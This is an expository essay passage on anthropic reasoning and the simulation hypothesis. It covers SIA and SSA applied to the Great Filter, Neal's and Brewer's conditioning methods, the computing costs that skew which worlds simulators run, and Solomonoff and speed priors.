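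### The filter ahead and the simulated civilisations

Something prevents most lifeless matter from turning into civilisations that spread visibly across space. This obstacle, often called the Great Filter, might lie in our past, if life or intelligence rarely arises, or in our future, if civilisations like ours rarely expand. Katja Grace argued in 2010 that SIA also implies the bleaker possibility, that the filter lies in our future.

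Let d be the chance that a star produces a civilisation at our stage, and e the chance that such a civilisation expands. Expanding civilisations would be visible, and we see none, so the product de must be small. Suppose it is about 10⁻⁸, and our prior is spread evenly over the eight factors of ten between d = 10⁻⁸ and d = 1. The probability that d exceeds 0.1 is then 1/8. SIA multiplies the probability of each value of d by d, because more civilisations at our stage mean more observers in our situation, and this raises the probability that d exceeds 0.1 to 90 per cent. If d exceeds 0.1, e is below 10⁻⁷, so fewer than one in ten million civilisations at our stage expand.

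Hanson and colleagues note the same effect in their model, where SIA favours more quiet civilisations per grabby one. In the Center on Long-Term Risk model, SIA divides the prior probability of each value of the expanding share by that value. That prior excludes shares below 1 per cent, so the model cannot produce a filter as severe as the one in the example.

The argument assumes that everyone in our situation lives in an unsimulated civilisation. Suppose instead that each expanding civilisation runs S simulations of civilisations at our stage. The number of civilisations in our situation per star is then

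d + deS.

If de is 10⁻⁸ and S is a trillion, the simulated part is 10,000 and the unsimulated part is at most 1. The total lies between 10,000 and 10,001 whatever the value of d, so SIA no longer favours a high d and a low e. It favours expansion instead, because a higher de would mean more simulations, but only up to the point where we should expect to see the expanding civilisations.

The simulated part far outweighs the rest only if S is much larger than 1/(de), which here is 100 million. This looks easy to achieve on figures that the Center on Long-Term Risk takes from Bostrom. The resources of the galaxy supercluster containing the Milky Way could simulate about 10²⁹ human lives per second. If fewer than 10¹² people live before a civilisation expands, using 10⁻¹⁷ of those resources for one second would match their number. If every grabby civilisation in the model runs a fixed number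 of such simulations, SIA gains a factor equal to the share of civilisations that expand, which cancels the division that produced the filter.

Adding simulations hardly changes the probability that we are alone. Under SIA, it stays at 0.2 per cent or less. Under SSA with all observers in the reference class, it is 85 to 89 per cent on the intermediate prior, depending on what the grabby civilisations simulate and how many resources they devote to it.

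The reply avoids the doomsday conclusion by implying that we are almost certainly simulated, so it gives little reassurance about the base world. If we assume that we are not simulated, the term deS drops out and SIA again weights each possibility by d. Someone who uses SIA should therefore conclude that we are probably simulated but that, if we are not, a severe filter probably lies ahead. People who think their choices matter far more in the base world have reason to take the second possibility into account.

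### Conditioning on everything one remembers

Neal proposes a method that uses neither sampling rule. Full non-indexical conditioning uses all of a person's evidence, including every memory, but treats it as a fact about what the world contains. You ask how probable it is, under each hypothesis, that somebody with exactly your memories exists, without adding that this person is you.

He illustrates the method with an experiment that recruits between 1 and 20 people, with each number equally likely. Every recruit tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you conditioned only on some recruit getting this sequence, 20 recruits would be about seven times as probable as one. But you also know that a recruit with your school, your taste in music and your opinion of rice pudding got it. The chance that any given recruit fits this description is tiny, so the chance that somebody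 does is almost exactly proportional to the number of recruits. Twenty recruits are therefore 20 times as probable as one, as under SIA.

The method gives the same result as SIA in the ensemble of crowded and sparse worlds, as long as exact copies of you are improbable. Let c be the chance that a civilisation in our situation contains someone with your exact memories. If c is one in a billion, a crowded world with 1,000 such civilisations is almost exactly 1,000 times as likely to contain you as a sparse world with one, and the odds are 250 to 1 in favour of the crowded hypothesis. If c is 1, both kinds of world are certain to contain you, and the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the sparse hypothesis. The two hypotheses are equally likely when c is about 1/4.

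Neal restricts his main argument to universes too small to contain anyone else with your exact memories, and warns against drawing conclusions from fantastic thought experiments. This restriction is a serious one for simulated people, because simulators can run the same program with the same seed as often as they like. The extra copies do not raise the probability that somebody has your memories.

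His case against SSA relies on imaginary companions. Suppose that Earth-like planets are found throughout the galaxy on one theory, but only in a ring containing one star in twenty on another. We discover that the Sun lies in the ring. SSA, with planet-dwellers as the reference class, favours the ring theory by 20 to 1, because only that theory guarantees that a planet-dweller lives in the ring. Suppose also that a few intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of every star, and that those in the Sun share all our data. If they apply SSA with star-dwellers as the reference class, they find the two theories equally probable, because a star in the ring should have an Earth-like planet on either theory. He objects that we and they should not reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

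If both groups use a class that includes everyone, they agree, but their conclusion depends on how many star-dwellers there are. They favour the ring theory by 20 to 1 if star-dwellers are rare, and consider the theories equally likely if star-dwellers vastly outnumber planet-dwellers. Yet the number of star-dwellers has no apparent bearing on where planets form. With Neal's method, both groups always consider the theories equally likely. This example is a strong objection to SSA, though less so for someone who already accepts the doomsday argument, which relies on the same kind of reasoning.

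### The 2026 reply to Neal

Brewer and colleagues took Neal's paper as their starting point but concluded that his method leaves out a piece of evidence. Their full indexical conditioning, a name Neal had used in passing for an option he rejected, multiplies two probabilities for a reasoner called Alice:

P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is the one selected, given that she exists).

Neal uses only the probability that Alice exists. The selection term divides by the number of observers, so a larger population no longer gains an advantage by giving her more chances to exist. In the ensemble of crowded and sparse worlds, this method favours the sparse hypothesis by 400 to 1, as SSA does.

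Their main objection is to what Neal's method implies about life elsewhere. Suppose Alice has spent her whole life in a prison cell and doesn't know, even to within many orders of magnitude, how often habitable planets produce life. With Neal's method and a prior spread evenly over those orders of magnitude, her existence alone makes her 99.9 per cent sure that life arises on more than one habitable planet in a thousand. With the selection term included, she learns only that the universe was reasonably likely to contain at least one observer. If there are N habitable planets and each produces observers with probability q, her existence is strong evidence against values of q far below 1/N but barely distinguishes between higher values.

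Neal objected that selection seems to require each person to have a unique "essence" that they somehow know, beyond their memories. Brewer and his co-authors answer that no random selection has to take place. They imagine a professor writing a program that draws conclusions from its user's memories. The professor cannot predict which observer will use the program, so if the universe contains N observers, the professor should give each a probability of 1/N of being the user.

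They accept a version of the doomsday argument, and they accept that the last survivor of a catastrophe would have some reason to believe that few people had ever lived. Neal regards both conclusions as absurd. They reply that any statistical method misleads people who receive unusual data, and that such people are a small minority. This reply defends the method's average performance but does not answer the objection about companions who share their data and still disagree.

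They also argue that the choice of reference class makes no real difference if the class is large enough for the question. Suppose Alice was born in Wales. The Welsh share of the world's population equals the Welsh share of the United Kingdom's population multiplied by the United Kingdom's share of the world's. Her birth in Wales is evidence about all three shares, and using a larger class only means that the analysis covers more of them.

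That works when the shares are unknown and must be estimated. It doesn't seem to work for the crowded and sparse worlds, where each hypothesis fixes every population in advance. Widening the reference class from civilisations at our level of technology to all civilisations changes the odds there from slightly favouring the crowded hypothesis to 400 to 1 against it. The authors would presumably call the narrower class too small, but they offer intuitive arguments for their claim and leave a formal theory of reference classes to later work.

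### Decisions instead of probabilities

Anthropic decision theory, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2011, is about what to do rather than what to believe. You keep your prior probabilities for the different worlds and choose the policy with the best expected result, given that everyone in your position will make the same choice.

The three counting rules correspond to three views of what is at stake in a bet. Suppose every civilisation in our situation must bet on the crowded or the sparse hypothesis, and each correct bet wins one unit. If the bettors care about total winnings, they should bet as if the odds were 250 to 1 for the crowded hypothesis, because 1,000 civilisations win in each matching crowded world. If they care about average winnings across all the civilisations in a world, they should bet as if the odds were 400 to 1 for the sparse hypothesis. If each world pays out only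 once, however many of its civilisations win, they should bet as if the odds were 4 to 1 for the sparse hypothesis.

The Center on Long-Term Risk prefers this approach and applies it to the alien model. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of welfare, should give a weight of 0.2 per cent to worlds in which we are alone. An average utilitarian should give them 70 to 94 per cent, depending on the prior. These weights are for making decisions, and they also take into account the volume of space our descendants could control. The calculation leaves out copies of us in short-lived simulations, on the assumption that much less depends on what they do.

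The weights also depend on what one expects civilisations to do when they meet. A total utilitarian who thinks they will very probably fight and destroy resources gives more weight to worlds in which we are alone, because more is at stake there. An average utilitarian who expects large gains from trade gives more weight to worlds with many civilisations. Simulators who only want to report a probability, with no bet or policy depending on it, cannot get one from this approach until they decide how to score the answer.

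## How the cost of computing skews what gets simulated

In the examples so far, simulators could run as many worlds of each kind as they liked. If computing power is limited, they may run many worlds that need little of it and few that need a lot. The less demanding worlds then make up most of any raw count of results, and perhaps most simulated people live in them. The size of this effect depends on how much computing power each kind of world needs, how simulators divide what they have, and what they want to find out.

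### What an ancestor simulation costs

Bostrom estimates how much computation an ancestor simulation would need from the activity of the brains in it. He assumes 100 billion people, 50 years of life each, 30 million seconds per year, and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second per brain. The low figure is an extrapolation from a piece of retina whose function engineers have reproduced, and the high one is based on the number of synapses and how often they fire. He gives the total as 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, but his inputs multiply to 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷, about fifteen times as many.

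The error makes little difference. Bostrom cites an estimate of 10⁴² operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. Such a computer would take at most 15 millionths of a second to simulate one complete history. It would take up to six months, instead of two weeks, to run the trillion simulations in Wehr's correction.

The estimate includes almost no computation for the world around the brains. Human senses take in at most about 10⁸ bits per second, so Bostrom treats the computation needed to simulate sensory input as negligible. Simulators could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant galaxies in compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looks through a microscope. But they might have to simulate every logic gate in a computer continuously, because users can check results that depend on those gates. If a simulated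 person noticed an inconsistency, the simulators could edit that person's memory or go back a few seconds and run the scene differently.

The computing power needed to simulate the same world can therefore vary widely. The essay *Simulation Inferences* illustrates this with emulators, programs that make a modern computer behave like an old games machine. An early emulator of Nintendo's NES console ran on a 25 MHz processor, but it was somewhat inaccurate, and some games had to be modified to work with it. A much more accurate one needs a 1,600 MHz processor. An emulation of the 1972 game *Pong* that simulates every transistor runs at ten frames per second at most on a 3,000 MHz processor.

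### Two ways to divide a budget

In *The Simplicity Assumption and Some Implications of the Simulation Argument*, Pieri (2021) argues that simulations that need little computing should be the most common. His simplicity assumption is that if we pick at random from all the simulations of a civilisation that anyone has ever run, the more computing a simulation needs, the less likely we are to pick it. By the indifference principle, simulated people should then expect to be in a simulation that needs little computing. Pieri notes that his assumption resembles Schmidhuber's speed prior, which gives less weight to programs that run for longer.

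To estimate how strong the effect is, he offers two models. He considers both unrealistic and expects the truth to lie between them.

In the first model, the cheapest simulation costs one unit and the simulators have n units to spend in each period. They must finish every simulation within the period. If n is 4, they can divide the budget in five ways:

4, 3 + 1, 2 + 2, 2 + 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 + 1.

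Pieri assumes that, over many periods, simulators use every division equally often. The five divisions contain seven simulations that use 1 unit of computing and one that uses 4 units, so the least demanding kind is seven times as common as the most demanding.

Mathematicians call these divisions the partitions of n and write their number as p(n). Hirschhorn (2013), in *The Number of 1's in the Partitions of n*, gives a simple way to count the ones. If you remove a 1 from a partition of n, you get a partition of n − 1, and you can reverse the step by putting the 1 back. So p(n − 1) partitions of n contain at least one 1. By the same reasoning, p(n − 2) contain at least two, and so on. The total number of ones is

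p(n − 1) + p(n − 2) + … + p(0).

For n = 4, the sum is 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. A simulation that needs n units of computing appears in only one partition, so the sum is also the ratio of the number of simulations that need the least computing to the number that need the most.

Pieri approximates the ratio as

exp(π√(2(n − 1)/3)) / (n − 1).

This approximation keeps only the first term of the sum, without its constant factor. For a thousandfold difference in cost it gives 1.6 × 10³², which he rounds to 10³². A more accurate formula in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (*A000070*) gives 5.9 × 10³². His result is therefore about right, although the ratio grows exponentially with the square root of the cost, not with the cost itself.

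The ratio is this large because the simulation that needs the most computing is so rare. When n is 1,000, Hirschhorn's approximation gives an average of only about 25 ones per partition, but only one of the roughly 2.4 × 10³¹ partitions uses the whole budget on a single simulation. Simulators able to run that simulation would choose it once in about 2.4 × 10³¹ periods, which is hard to believe if they had a reason to run it.

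In the second model, a large simulation can run over many periods, and simulations of each size get the same total computing power. If each size gets K units, the simulators can run K simulations that need one unit each and K/n simulations that need n units each. The smallest kind is then n times as common, or 1,000 times as common when the larger kind needs 1,000 units. Pieri notes that the running times of processes on UNIX computers follow a similar pattern. He thinks this model includes too many large simulations, since simulators with slow machines would wait for faster ones instead of starting a run that takes decades.

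The two models disagree much less when the budget is large. Pieri's own counting formula contradicts his claim that the exponential ratio holds for every budget of at least n units. Across all partitions of a budget B, simulations that use n units appear p(B − n) + p(B − 2n) + … times. As B increases, this count grows proportionally faster than the count of simulations that need little computation.

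| Cost of the larger simulation | Budget per period | Simulations of cost 1 for each larger one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 97 |
| 10 | 20 | 48.5 |
| 10 | 45 | 26.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.9 × 10³² |
| 1,000 | 1 million | about 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 million | about 1,070 |

As the budget grows, the ratio approaches n, as in the second model. The exponential version therefore applies only to simulations near the limit of the budget.

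The size of the ratio also depends on how we count the ways to divide the budget. If we count 3 + 1 and 1 + 3 separately, because either of two projects could get the larger share, the ratio for n = 1,000 rises from about 10³³ to 10³⁰³. We cannot use the indifference principle to decide which count is right, because it does not cover how often simulators choose each division.

### From cheap worlds to empty skies

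Pieri uses the simplicity assumption to make predictions about our future. He estimates that the cost C of a simulation is at least proportional to

ST / A,

where S is the size of the region that the simulators compute in detail, T is how long the simulation runs, and A is its level of approximation, roughly the shortest distance over which the program computes anything. The formula is only schematic. In three dimensions, halving that distance multiplies the number of cells by eight, not two. But Pieri keeps A constant, so his predictions depend on S and T. He measures S by the number of atoms.

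Simulators could match our observations so far by computing only one or two light years around the Sun in detail. The stars within 25 light years have a total mass of around 100 Suns, so a simulation that includes them takes about 100 times as much computation. It would be 100 times rarer on the linear model and a billion times rarer on the exponential one. Including the whole Milky Way increases the computation by a factor of about 10¹².

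Pieri concludes that humanity is very unlikely to achieve interstellar travel and has at most a 1 per cent chance of contact with another intelligent species. This would explain why we see no aliens. He also expects simulators to end most simulations soon after a milestone they wanted to study.

The estimate of S is doubtful because about 99.85 per cent of the solar system's mass is in the Sun, whose interior nobody can examine atom by atom. Pieri argues that simulators need to compute nearby matter in detail because people can probe it, whereas people can only look at distant matter. This is a reason to compute the ground beneath a spacecraft that lands on a distant planet, but not every atom of the planet's star.

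If most of the computing goes into simulating brains, as Bostrom thinks, a small crew near another star would add almost nothing. A civilisation that filled the galaxy with people would add a great deal, so the argument gives more reason to expect that we will not spread in large numbers than that we will not travel. Simulating contact with aliens would also take less computing than Pieri supposes. A second civilisation as populous as ours would roughly double the computing needed, so on the linear model such simulations would still be half as common as those of our civilisation alone.

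Pieri accepts that his predictions fail if much more efficient algorithms exist. The Sun contains about 10⁵⁷ atoms and the Milky Way about 10¹² times as many. If the computation required grew with the logarithm of the number of atoms, simulating the galaxy would take only about a fifth more computation than simulating the solar system.

Even if the estimates of the computation required are right, the 1 per cent limit does not follow from either model. Suppose simulations require from 1 to 10¹² units of computation and the linear model holds. Simulations that require exactly 100 units are a hundredth as common as those that require 1, but there are so many levels above 100 that about 82 per cent of all simulations require at least 100 units. In the partition model with a total of 10¹² units, the figure is about 63 per cent. The extra computation might go into finer detail or longer histories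 instead of more stars, so these figures do not make interstellar travel likely. But to get Pieri's limit, we would have to assume that simulators choose between only two sizes of world.

Our own history is also a problem for the argument, because a world in which nobody reaches the Moon would take less computing to simulate than ours. Pieri replies that our exploration so far has added little computing compared with what a galactic civilisation would require, and that we may be close to the simplest civilisation that simulators would find interesting. He adds that some might already count our exploration of the solar system as strong evidence against the simulation hypothesis.

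In his view, expansion across the galaxy would make the simulation hypothesis extremely unlikely. That also depends on how often unsimulated civilisations expand. If one in a thousand of them expands, compared with one in ten thousand simulated civilisations, the likelihood ratio against being simulated is only 10.

### What simulators want

Pieri gives several reasons to think that simulators would choose worlds that need little computing power. A scientist who needs many runs would use the simplest world that has all the features of interest. Low-compute worlds can also run on weak machines, or inside other simulations, where computing power is scarcer. A few enthusiasts could run enough of them to outnumber all the worlds that need more power. Pieri compares low-compute worlds to old Atari games, which people still play on small devices and inside newer games, and which researchers use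 to train AI systems.

But the scientist's choice depends on which features they want to study. Someone who studies how civilisations spread between stars has to include the stars, and a million simulations without them would not help. The Atari comparison is also limited, as Pieri concedes, because nobody lives inside those games. A large number of simulations that need little computing affects what we can infer about our position only if they contain people with evidence like ours.

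In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019), Turchin, Batin and colleagues classify simulations by purpose, size, cost, creator and relation to the real world. Several of the purposes involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general abilities comparable to or beyond a human's. The number of simulations they expect varies widely.

| Purpose | Expected number of simulations |
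|---|---|
| Confining a new AGI in a virtual world | Between ten and thousands |
| Studying how self-improving AI arises, and making hostile AGIs unsure whether they are simulated | Perhaps trillions |
| Estimating how common different kinds of civilisation are | Many |
| Bringing back the dead from records of their lives | One may be enough |
| Entertainment | Most simulations, if present trends continue |

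Simulations could range in size from the whole universe to a single observer, and in duration from trillions of years to a fraction of a second. By one estimate, computing every atom in the observable universe at its real speed might take more than 10⁸⁰ operations per second, compared with 10¹⁵ to 10²⁰ for one human mind. This difference is a reason to expect simulations that need less computation to be the most common, although they may have more glitches. Every simulation still needs enough computation to produce a conscious mind that can do whatever its inhabitant does.

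Their most probable type is a simulation that needs little computing power, centres on one observer and is set near the arrival of self-improving AI, run for science or entertainment. It might also be one designed to contain as many observers as possible. The creators could be aliens who never had ancestors like us.

Turchin and colleagues call this conclusion very tentative. The numbers in the table are guesses about the aims of beings who may be quite unlike us, and they differ between purposes by a factor of up to a trillion. Adding the whole galaxy has an equally large effect in Pieri's linear model, so a mistake about purposes could outweigh everything we know about how much computing simulations need.

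Turchin and colleagues base their main estimates on the number of runs, but they also discuss a counting rule that could remove part of the skew. If a computer running a mind were sliced into two thinner computers, each performing the same computation with half the energy, the count of minds would rise from one to two, although the computation had not changed. To avoid this, we could weight each mind by the energy its computation uses. A mind that took a thousand times as much energy would then count a thousand times as much, exactly offsetting its rarity in the linear model. The rule does not help if the extra energy goes into computing stars instead of minds.

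### Lone minds with faked surroundings

The way to give someone our experiences with the least computing may be to simulate one mind and only as much of the world as that mind notices. Everyone else would be what Bostrom calls "shadow-people", whom the simulators compute just well enough to keep the one fully simulated person from becoming suspicious. He argues that for most simulated people to be the only mind in their simulation, such simulations would have to be about 100 billion times as common as ancestor simulations.

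On the linear model, if brains account for nearly all the computing, an ancestor simulation with 100 billion people takes about 100 billion times as much computing as a simulation of one person. If both kinds of simulation received equal computing, there would be as many lone minds as people in ancestor simulations, and a simulated person would have an even chance of being either. On the exponential model, nearly all simulated people would be alone.

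Convincing shadow-people might take a lot of computation, however. Your friends have to remember what you told them and respond sensibly for decades, and it is not obvious that simulators could do this with much less computation than a real mind needs. Bostrom doubts that we know whether anything could behave exactly like a person without being conscious. If each shadow-person needs even one per cent of the computation of a real person, and you deal with a thousand of them, your simulation needs eleven times as much computation as your mind alone. On the linear model, lone minds would then make up about 8 per cent of simulated people.

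Pieri admits that, under the simplicity assumption, we are overwhelmingly likely to be lone minds unless we rule that out, so he assumes that we are not. He adds that his predictions would still apply to the world as a lone mind perceives it, because a more extensive world takes more computation to keep consistent. But one person can see only a limited amount in a lifetime, and showing them another star may take no more computation than showing them another city. This makes the argument against interstellar travel much weaker. To keep his predictions, Pieri needs to explain why simulators who save computation by leaving out distant stars would not save more by leaving out other people.

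### Worlds too cheap to answer the question

Simulating a world in less detail saves computing, but the simulation is of little use if the missing detail changes the result, as the missing gas drag did in the moon example.

The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to their neighbours, illustrates when a short cut is possible. A small pattern called a glider moves diagonally at a constant speed, so we can work out where it will be after a million steps without computing them. *Simulation Inferences* gives the example of Hashlife, an algorithm that stores patterns that occur repeatedly and reuses the results, which often reduces the computation enormously. For other patterns, nobody knows how to find the outcome without doing most of the work of running the steps.

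The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no way to predict its outcome with less work than the process itself takes. Some people argue that if most physical processes are like this, we are less likely to be simulated. Simulators could not predict their own world's future in full detail before it happened, so they would have less reason to build simulated worlds.

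This argument applies to exact forecasts, which simulators may rarely need. Engineers can test a jet engine without reproducing every eddy of air that will pass through it, because they only need to know how eddies usually behave. Similarly, simulators who want to know how often civilisations go to war can run many worlds that differ in detail and count the wars. They may also want to study events that never happened in their own world, which have no deadline.

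Even when a process is computationally irreducible, a faster computer can perform the same steps in less time. If the important processes in history take place in brains, and Bostrom's estimates are right, simulators could run through centuries almost instantly without a shortcut. If history depended on the exact motion of every molecule, they could save computation only by giving up the exact answer. Simulators should therefore favor worlds that need less computation most strongly when they want statistics that don't depend much on fine detail.

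### How simulators can correct the skew

Simulators who use an ensemble to learn about their own world can correct for having run too many worlds that need little computing. Suppose they run 9,900 such worlds, 30 per cent of which go to war, and 100 worlds that need a lot of computing, 80 per cent of which do. Then 2,970 + 80 = 3,050 of the 10,000 worlds go to war, a raw rate of 30.5 per cent.

That rate reflects the simulators' budget. Suppose they think their own world is equally likely to resemble either kind. They should then give the two kinds equal weight:

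0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.55.

The corrected rate is 55 per cent, but it is less precise. The standard error of the raw rate is about 0.5 percentage points. For the corrected rate it is

√(0.25 × 0.21/9,900 + 0.25 × 0.16/100) ≈ 0.020,

or 2 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 51 to 59 per cent. Nearly all of this error comes from the 100 costly worlds, each of which now counts 99 times as much as a cheap one. A million more cheap worlds would hardly reduce it. To halve the error, the simulators would need about 400 costly worlds.

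The simulators have to get the weights from somewhere other than the runs. If they think there is a 10 per cent chance that their world resembles the computationally demanding kind, the corrected rate is 35 per cent, and if they think the chance is 90 per cent, it is 75 per cent. This difference is far larger than the sampling error. The more demanding worlds do not automatically deserve more weight, since the extra computation may have gone into details unrelated to war.

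Reweighting can't help if the simulators ran no worlds that need a lot of computing. The rate of war in those worlds could then be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. If the two kinds of world are weighted equally, the overall rate could be anywhere from 15 to 65 per cent, however many worlds that need little computing the simulators ran.

The people inside these worlds should not make the same correction. If every world contains the same number of people, 99 per cent of them live in the worlds that take less computing. If nobody can tell which kind of world they are in, then by the indifference principle each should put the chance of war in their own world at 30.5 per cent, although the simulators use the same 10,000 results to put the chance in theirs at 55 per cent.

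## How program length skews which worlds appear

Simulators with a limited budget have a reason to run worlds that need little computing. But if a computer instead runs programs typed at random, worlds with short programs appear more often than worlds with long ones, even if the short programs take far longer to run. Several researchers have used this skew as a prior for hypotheses about our own world, including the hypothesis that it is a simulation.

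### Why random programs produce orderly worlds

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, following a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine when given the right program, so it can compute anything an ordinary computer can.

Suppose we write its program by tossing a coin for each bit. The machine stops reading when the program is complete, and no complete program is the beginning of another. The chance of tossing a particular program of L bits is then 2⁻ᴸ. The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff devised around 1960, gives each output x the total chance of all the programs that produce it:

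P(x) = Σ 2⁻ᴸ,

where the sum covers every program that outputs x, and L is the length of each.

A program of perhaps 100 bits can print a million 1s with a loop. To print a particular string of a million bits with no pattern, a program has to contain something like a copy of the string, so it needs about a million bits. If we tossed a coin for each bit of the output, the two outputs would be equally likely. If we toss a coin for each bit of the program instead, the string of 1s is about 2⁹⁹⁹⁹⁰⁰ times as likely.

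In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, Schmidhuber (1997) applied this to whole universes, treating a universe's history as a string of symbols that lists its state at each moment. If the universe has simple laws, a program can produce that string from just the first state and a rule for computing each next state.

Few strings are this orderly. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself. Schmidhuber argues that our universe is one of the exceptions, since every electron appears to behave the same way and dropped bread regularly hits the floor. Many programs would produce our history so far, and most of them are very long. But the coding theorem implies that the shortest program for an output contributes at least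 a fixed share of the output's total probability, and that share depends only on the machine. He concludes that our universe probably runs on a short program and that its regularities will probably continue.

### Running every program at once

A computer can also run all possible programs instead of picking them at random. It cannot run them one after another, because some never stop, so Schmidhuber describes a way to interleave them. The first program on a list runs on every second step, the second runs on every second remaining step, and so on. Program k then gets one step in every 2ᵏ, and the computer eventually reaches every moment of every computable universe. The inhabitants would not notice the long waits between moments.

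The program that does all this is very short, while a program for one particular universe may be very long. The physicist Max Tegmark makes the same point about whole numbers, in a passage that *The Beginning and the End* (2013) quotes to criticise his argument. A trivial program can list all the whole numbers, but a program that prints one typical number with a million digits must contain about a million digits of information.

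If our universe contains true randomness, a program that computes every possible history could be much shorter than one that computes only ours, because it doesn't have to specify how any random event turned out. Schmidhuber therefore considers a set-up in which all universes run simpler, and so more attractive, than one in which only ours does.

### The cost of finding the observer

A short program that computes everything is not yet a useful theory of what we observe. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, illustrates the problem with the counting numbers. Write them in binary and join them together:

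1 10 11 100 101 110 111 …

The resulting string contains every finite string of bits, so it includes a complete record of our universe. But writing down the position of that record takes as many bits as the record itself, and we can't use the string to predict anything until we know the position.

Hutter therefore requires a complete theory to have two parts, one that generates the world and one that locates the observer in it, and he counts the length of both. This removes most of the saving from running every universe. Suppose the program that runs them all is 200 bits long and the program for ours is 500. Picking ours out of the collection means specifying its program, which brings the total to about 700 bits, so it is shorter to write the 500-bit program directly.

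Locating an observer within a universe also takes bits. Identifying one planet out of eight takes 3 bits, one star out of 100 billion about 37, and one person out of eight billion about 33. If two worlds have equally short programs but one contains more people, each person in the larger world needs a longer address, which cancels the extra weight that world would get from having more people. In the coin toss that creates one person on heads and a hundred on tails, a room number between 1 and 100 takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, so each occupant gets a hundredth of the weight of tails. The hundred shares add up to the original weight, so the credence in tails stays at 1/2, as under SSA.

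This assumes that every address is equally long. In a world with a trillion rooms, "the first room" takes far fewer bits to specify than a typical room number, so the universal prior gives its occupant more weight, contrary to the indifference principle. Paul Christiano's argument about minds inside the prior relies on such easily described places.

### A simulated world with a shorter program

The universal prior can favour the hypothesis that we are simulated even if simulated people are rare. Suppose the shortest program that computes our world directly, from its laws and its starting conditions, has 500 bits. Another world has simpler laws, and its program has only 150 bits. At some point its inhabitants build a computer that runs our world, and 300 more bits are enough to find that computer and read out our world from it. The nested route has 150 + 300 = 450 bits. Both routes need the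 same further bits to find a particular person in our world, so those cancel. The odds in favour of simulation are

2⁻⁴⁵⁰ / 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ = 2⁵⁰,

or about a million billion to one.

These numbers are invented because nobody knows the real lengths, and the conclusion depends entirely on them. If finding the computer took 360 bits instead of 300, the nested route would take 510 bits and the odds would be about a thousand to one against simulation. If our own world had a program of 140 bits, the nested route would be longer even without the bits needed to find the computer.

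The 300 bits are the most doubtful part. They can pick out one place among 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, but that is too few if the people in the simpler world run every program, as in Schmidhuber's scheme. Picking our world out of that collection takes about 500 bits, which brings the nested route to at least 650. That route can be shorter only if those people run worlds like ours much more often than a computer running random programs would, perhaps because they look for worlds with intelligent life. The argument therefore depends on an assumption about what simulators want, as Pieri's did.

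### When running time counts

The universal prior ignores how long a program takes to run. *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) points out that it gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. Schmidhuber's alternative starts from the fastest way of running every program, which his *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* calls FAST.

The earlier scheme runs programs far down the list very slowly. A 10-bit program comes after more than a thousand shorter ones, so it gets less than one step in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. FAST instead works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of L bits, where L is at most i, for 2ⁱ⁻ᴸ steps. A program's time doubles with each new phase and halves with each additional bit, so a 10-bit program gets at least about one step in a thousand.

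The speed prior gives each phase half the weight of the one before:

S(x) = Σ 2⁻ⁱ Sᵢ(x), for i = 1, 2, 3, …

Here Sᵢ(x) is the sum of 2⁻ᴸ over the programs that output x within phase i. We can think of it as a game in which a player first tosses a coin to set the time allowed, with each doubling of the time halving its probability, and then tosses a coin for each bit of the program. Every bit the machine reads halves the remaining time.

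A program that needs T steps succeeds in the first phase i where 2ⁱ⁻ᴸ is at least T, and in every later phase. Adding up those phases gives it a weight of about 2 × 2⁻²ᴸ/T. Length counts twice because a longer program is less likely to come up and also gets less time when it does. A simpler speed prior counts length once and gives each program a weight of 2⁻ᴸ/T.

Suppose the nested route takes 2⁸⁰ times as many steps as the direct one, because the computer has to run the whole outer world as well as ours. The three priors then give different results.

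| Prior | Weight of a program with L bits and T steps | Odds in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 2⁻ᴸ | 2⁵⁰ to 1 for simulation |
| Speed prior, length counted once | 2⁻ᴸ/T | 2³⁰ to 1 against simulation |
| Schmidhuber's formula | about 2 × 2⁻²ᴸ/T | 2²⁰ to 1 for simulation |

With the simpler speed prior, the extra running time outweighs the saved bits, and the odds are about a billion to one against simulation. With Schmidhuber's own formula, the nested route is still favored by about a million to one, because its 50 saved bits count as 100. Its running time would have to be more than 2¹⁰⁰ times as long as the direct route's to reverse that.

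The factor of 2⁸⁰ is invented, like the lengths. Schmidhuber argues that nesting need not slow a simulation dramatically. If the time needed to compute the first n steps of the outer world grows only in proportion to n, people in that world can run simulations as fast as the original computer could, apart from a constant factor. But that constant could be 2⁸⁰ or more.

He includes time because any real programmer has limits. An observer who assumes that the programmer used the most efficient method, and that very late phases are very unlikely, arrives at the speed prior. Under this prior, the probability that our universe will last 2ⁿ times as long as it has so far is at most 2⁻ⁿ, or less than one in a thousand for n = 10. Events that look random, such as neutron decay, should also follow a hidden pattern that a short and fast program could generate. Most physicists regard such decays as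 truly random, so finding a pattern would be striking evidence for his view. Failing to find one would be weaker evidence against it, since the pattern might be hard to recognise.

### Leuenberger's two doors

Leuenberger (2021), in *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, applies the universal prior to the question of whether one is an original or a copy. A scientist scans a philosopher's brain and simulates it on a supercomputer, along with her body and the room she is in. The original and the copy talk by video, and neither can tell which of them is the original. Each must then leave by one of two doors. Behind the red door, the original gets a large reward and the copy is tortured to death. Behind the blue door, the original gets nothing and the copy dies painlessly. The indifference principle gives each an even chance of being the copy, and the reward is not worth that risk of torture,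 so the principle recommends the blue door.

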